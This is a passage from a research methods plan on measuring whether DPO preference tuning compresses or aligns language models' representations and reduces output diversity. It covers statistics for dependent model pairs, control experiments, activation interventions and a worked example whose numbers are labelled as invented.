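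Debiased CKA can serve as the global measure and neighbour overlap as the local one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* adds a useful variant that counts a shared neighbour only to the extent that both models place it at a similar distance. After scaling each model's distances, it gives the pair a weight of

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X-\log D_Y|}{\tau}\right).$$

If one model places two prompts twice as far apart as the other does, the weight is 0.5 for $\tau=1$ and almost zero for $\tau=0.01$. If plain neighbour overlap rose but this stricter score did not, the models would agree more on which prompts are related, but no more on how closely.

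### Why 28 pairs are not 28 observations

Each of the eight models appears in seven pairs. If Llama has an unusual geometry, all seven of its scores will be low together. Neuroscientists have the same problem when they correlate the brain activity of every pair of people in a study. Chen, Taylor and colleagues (2019), in *Untangling the Relatedness among Correlations, Part III*, model each pair's score as an overall mean, a contribution from each of the two people, and a remainder. If $\lambda^2$ is the variance of the individual contributions and $\sigma^2$ that of the remainder, two pairs with one member in common have a correlation of

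$$\rho=\frac{\lambda^2}{2\lambda^2+\sigma^2},$$

which lies between 0 and 0.5. Pairs with no common member are uncorrelated.

With eight models, each pair shares a member with 12 of the other 27 pairs. If $v$ is the variance of a single pair's score, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{v}{28}\left(1+12\rho\right).$$

At $\rho=0.5$, this variance is seven times what it would be for independent pairs, so the 28 pairs provide only as much information as four independent ones. Treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 2.6.

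The remedy is to resample models, not pairs. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019) describes this procedure for human subjects. Here, each resample draws eight base models with replacement, includes all their checkpoints, and recomputes $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$ from the pairs among them. Some models will appear more than once, and the calculation must leave out any pair of a model with itself. The 16 tuned models are not 16 independent units, because the two that share a base are related.

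A permutation test suits such a small sample. If preference tuning made no difference, the labels "SFT" and "DPO" on each base model's two checkpoints would be interchangeable. With eight base models, swapping the labels in every combination gives $2^8=256$ values of $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/256. Eight models are still few; *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* requires at least 12 subjects for its own test across people.

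The prompts are also a sample, so a different 500 would give a somewhat different result. Resampling them with replacement is a problem for debiased CKA because repeated prompts bring back the self-comparisons that debiasing removes. *Computational mechanisms underlying cortical responses to the affordance properties of visual scenes* avoided repeats by drawing 90% of the stimuli without replacement. But for a statistic that behaves like an average, the spread of estimates from such large subsamples is only about a third of the true standard error. If each subsample contains a share $f$ of the prompts, the variance across subsamples is $(1-f)/f$ times the true sampling variance. This factor is 1/9 for 90% and exactly 1 for half, so random halves give the right spread without a correction.

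Resampling models and prompts together overstates the uncertainty. Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, showed that this counts the variance from noise and from the interaction between the two factors three times. With $V_m$ from resampling only models, $V_p$ from only prompts and $V_{mp}$ from both, their correction is

$$V=2\,(V_m+V_p)-V_{mp}.$$

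Drift, spread and output diversity are simpler to analyze because each concerns a single model. Each of the eight base models contributes one change per measure, and these changes can be averaged directly. Liu and colleagues averaged the changes across their seven model lines and also reported how many lines changed in the same direction as the average.

### A worked example with invented numbers

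Suppose the team measures the 28 pairs on the 500 open-ended prompts, at the last token before the answer and at half depth. All the numbers here are invented. For simplicity, every pair at a given stage has the same threshold $\tau$ from the shuffled prompts.

| Stage | Average raw CKA | Threshold | Calibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.341 |
| SFT | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.494 |
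| DPO, different data | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.511 |
| DPO, same data | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.567 |

The calibrated score for the base models is $(0.42-0.12)/(1-0.12)=0.341$. Similarity rises by 0.226 from the base models to the DPO models trained on the same preference data. Most of that rise, 0.153, comes from SFT, and DPO adds 0.073. When the preference data differ, DPO adds only 0.017.

Suppose the 28 differences, which average 0.017, have a standard deviation of 0.040. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of $0.040/\sqrt{28}=0.0076$ and a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.032. This interval excludes zero, so the effect seems small but real.

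Now suppose that resampling gives standard deviations of 0.017 for models, 0.010 for prompts and 0.021 for both. The corrected variance is

$$2\,(0.017^2+0.010^2)-0.021^2=0.000337,$$

so the standard error is 0.018. With eight models, the 95% interval is roughly −0.027 to 0.060, and the apparent effect is no longer distinguishable from zero.

The difference between same-data and different-data pairs is 0.056. If its standard error is 0.015, the interval is 0.020 to 0.091. The team could conclude that shared preference data made the models more alike, and that SFT was associated with a larger rise. It could not conclude that preference tuning itself had no effect, because the data are compatible with an increase of up to 0.060.

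### Controls

The positive control is a model whose answers are known to have lost their variety. To make one, the team starts from an SFT checkpoint, picks one answer for each open-ended prompt, and trains the model on those answers until nearly all 16 samples per prompt agree. The team can train on the test prompts themselves because the collapse doesn't need to generalize to other prompts. Repeating this with several base models and the same answers also tests whether the models' internal representations become more similar when the models behave identically.

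This control may leave within-prompt spread on the SFT checkpoint's answers unchanged, because a model can learn to write one answer and still represent other answers distinctly when it reads them. That result would not show whether the measure can detect a real loss. The team can test this by halving the length of the recorded deviations within each prompt, which should reduce the measured within-prompt variance by exactly 75%.

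The negative control continues training the SFT checkpoint on broad text. Any further training changes a model, so some of the changes after DPO may have nothing to do with preferences. Ettinger and colleagues released sample mixes of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text that would be suitable. Training should stop when the control has drifted as far from the SFT checkpoint as the DPO model has, because the same number of steps could produce very different amounts of drift.

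Broad text may also change output diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' outputs can be too uniform or too varied compared with a target set of texts, and that fine-tuning can correct either fault. The team should therefore measure the control's output diversity instead of assuming it stays the same.

Another useful control is to run DPO on the same pairs but choose the preferred answer in each pair at random. This keeps the prompts, answers and loss but removes any consistent preference. If it changes the activations as much as ordinary DPO does, the change does not come from the preferences.

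### Restoring the missing variation

Even if activations and answers both become less varied, the activations may simply reflect the text. An intervention can test whether variation in the activations affects the variety of answers. This is straightforward here because the SFT and DPO checkpoints of the same base model have matching units.

1. For one prompt, average the SFT model's half-depth states over the first sentence of each of its 16 answers. Subtract the mean of the 16 results, which leaves one deviation per answer.
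2. Have the DPO model answer the same prompt 16 times. In each run, add a different deviation at half depth, from the last prompt token to the end of the first sentence.
3. Scale the deviations so that the DPO model's within-prompt variance matches the SFT model's.
4. Count the distinct ideas in the new answers and rate their quality.

Almost any disturbance to a model's activations can make its answers more varied, even if only by lowering their quality. *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026) steers activations to get more varied outputs, which does not require an earlier collapse. The test should therefore compare the prompt's own deviations with random vectors of the same length and with deviations taken from other prompts. If the prompt's own deviations restore more variety than these controls at the same quality, the later layers can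 still turn internal variation into different answers.

The reverse intervention tests whether losing the variation is enough to make the answers less diverse. The team removes from the SFT model the main directions along which its answers to a prompt differ, then checks whether its output diversity falls to the DPO model's level. As a control, the team also removes randomly chosen directions of equal strength.

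If the DPO model's answers stay uniform despite the added variation, the narrowing probably happens in later layers or at the output. Passing the DPO model's final states through the SFT model's output layer would test the output layer. If variety returns, the change in the output layer is responsible for the narrowing.

However, a change can take effect in one part of a model but be produced by weights in another. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another and found that changes in the lower layers' weights altered how the model turned its representation of a text into an answer.

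### Reading the results

The table lists the conclusion each pattern would support. Spread means both total variance and effective rank. To measure within-prompt spread, both checkpoints process the SFT model's answers. Cross-model similarity is the different-data version of $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$.

| Drift | Across-prompt spread | Within-prompt spread | Cross-model similarity | Output diversity | Best-supported explanation |
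|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Narrowing only at the output layer |
| Clear | Falls | Falls | Same or falls | Falls | Compression inside each model |
| Clear | Same | Same | Rises | Same or falls | Convergence between models without compression |
| Clear | Falls | Falls | Rises | Falls | Compression onto shared directions |
| Clear only in chat format | Falls only in chat format | Same | Rises only in chat format or before calibration | Same | Measurement artefact |

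Real results will probably be more mixed. For example, across-prompt spread might rise while within-prompt spread falls, which would suggest that the model separates requests more sharply but distinguishes less between possible answers. Confirming the output-layer explanation also requires swapping the output layers, because a small change in the final state can have the same effect on the answers. Any change that appears at the same size in the broad-text control is an effect of further training in general.

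Before the main runs, the team should write down what would count against collapse. Kou and colleagues registered their predictions in advance and reported that several had failed. A non-significant change isn't enough to count against collapse, since a small or noisy study would produce one even if collapse were real.

A better criterion sets a margin, such as a 10% loss of spread relative to the SFT checkpoint. If output diversity clearly falls on open-ended prompts and the interval for the change in within-prompt spread is −4% to 3%, the result counts against compression within prompts, because the interval excludes a 10% loss. An interval of −25% to 10% would be inconclusive, because it includes both no change and losses well beyond the margin. The same reasoning applies to across-prompt spread and to $\Delta_{\text{pref}}$, each with its own margin. It holds only if the artificial shrinking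 shows that the measures can detect a loss as large as the margin.
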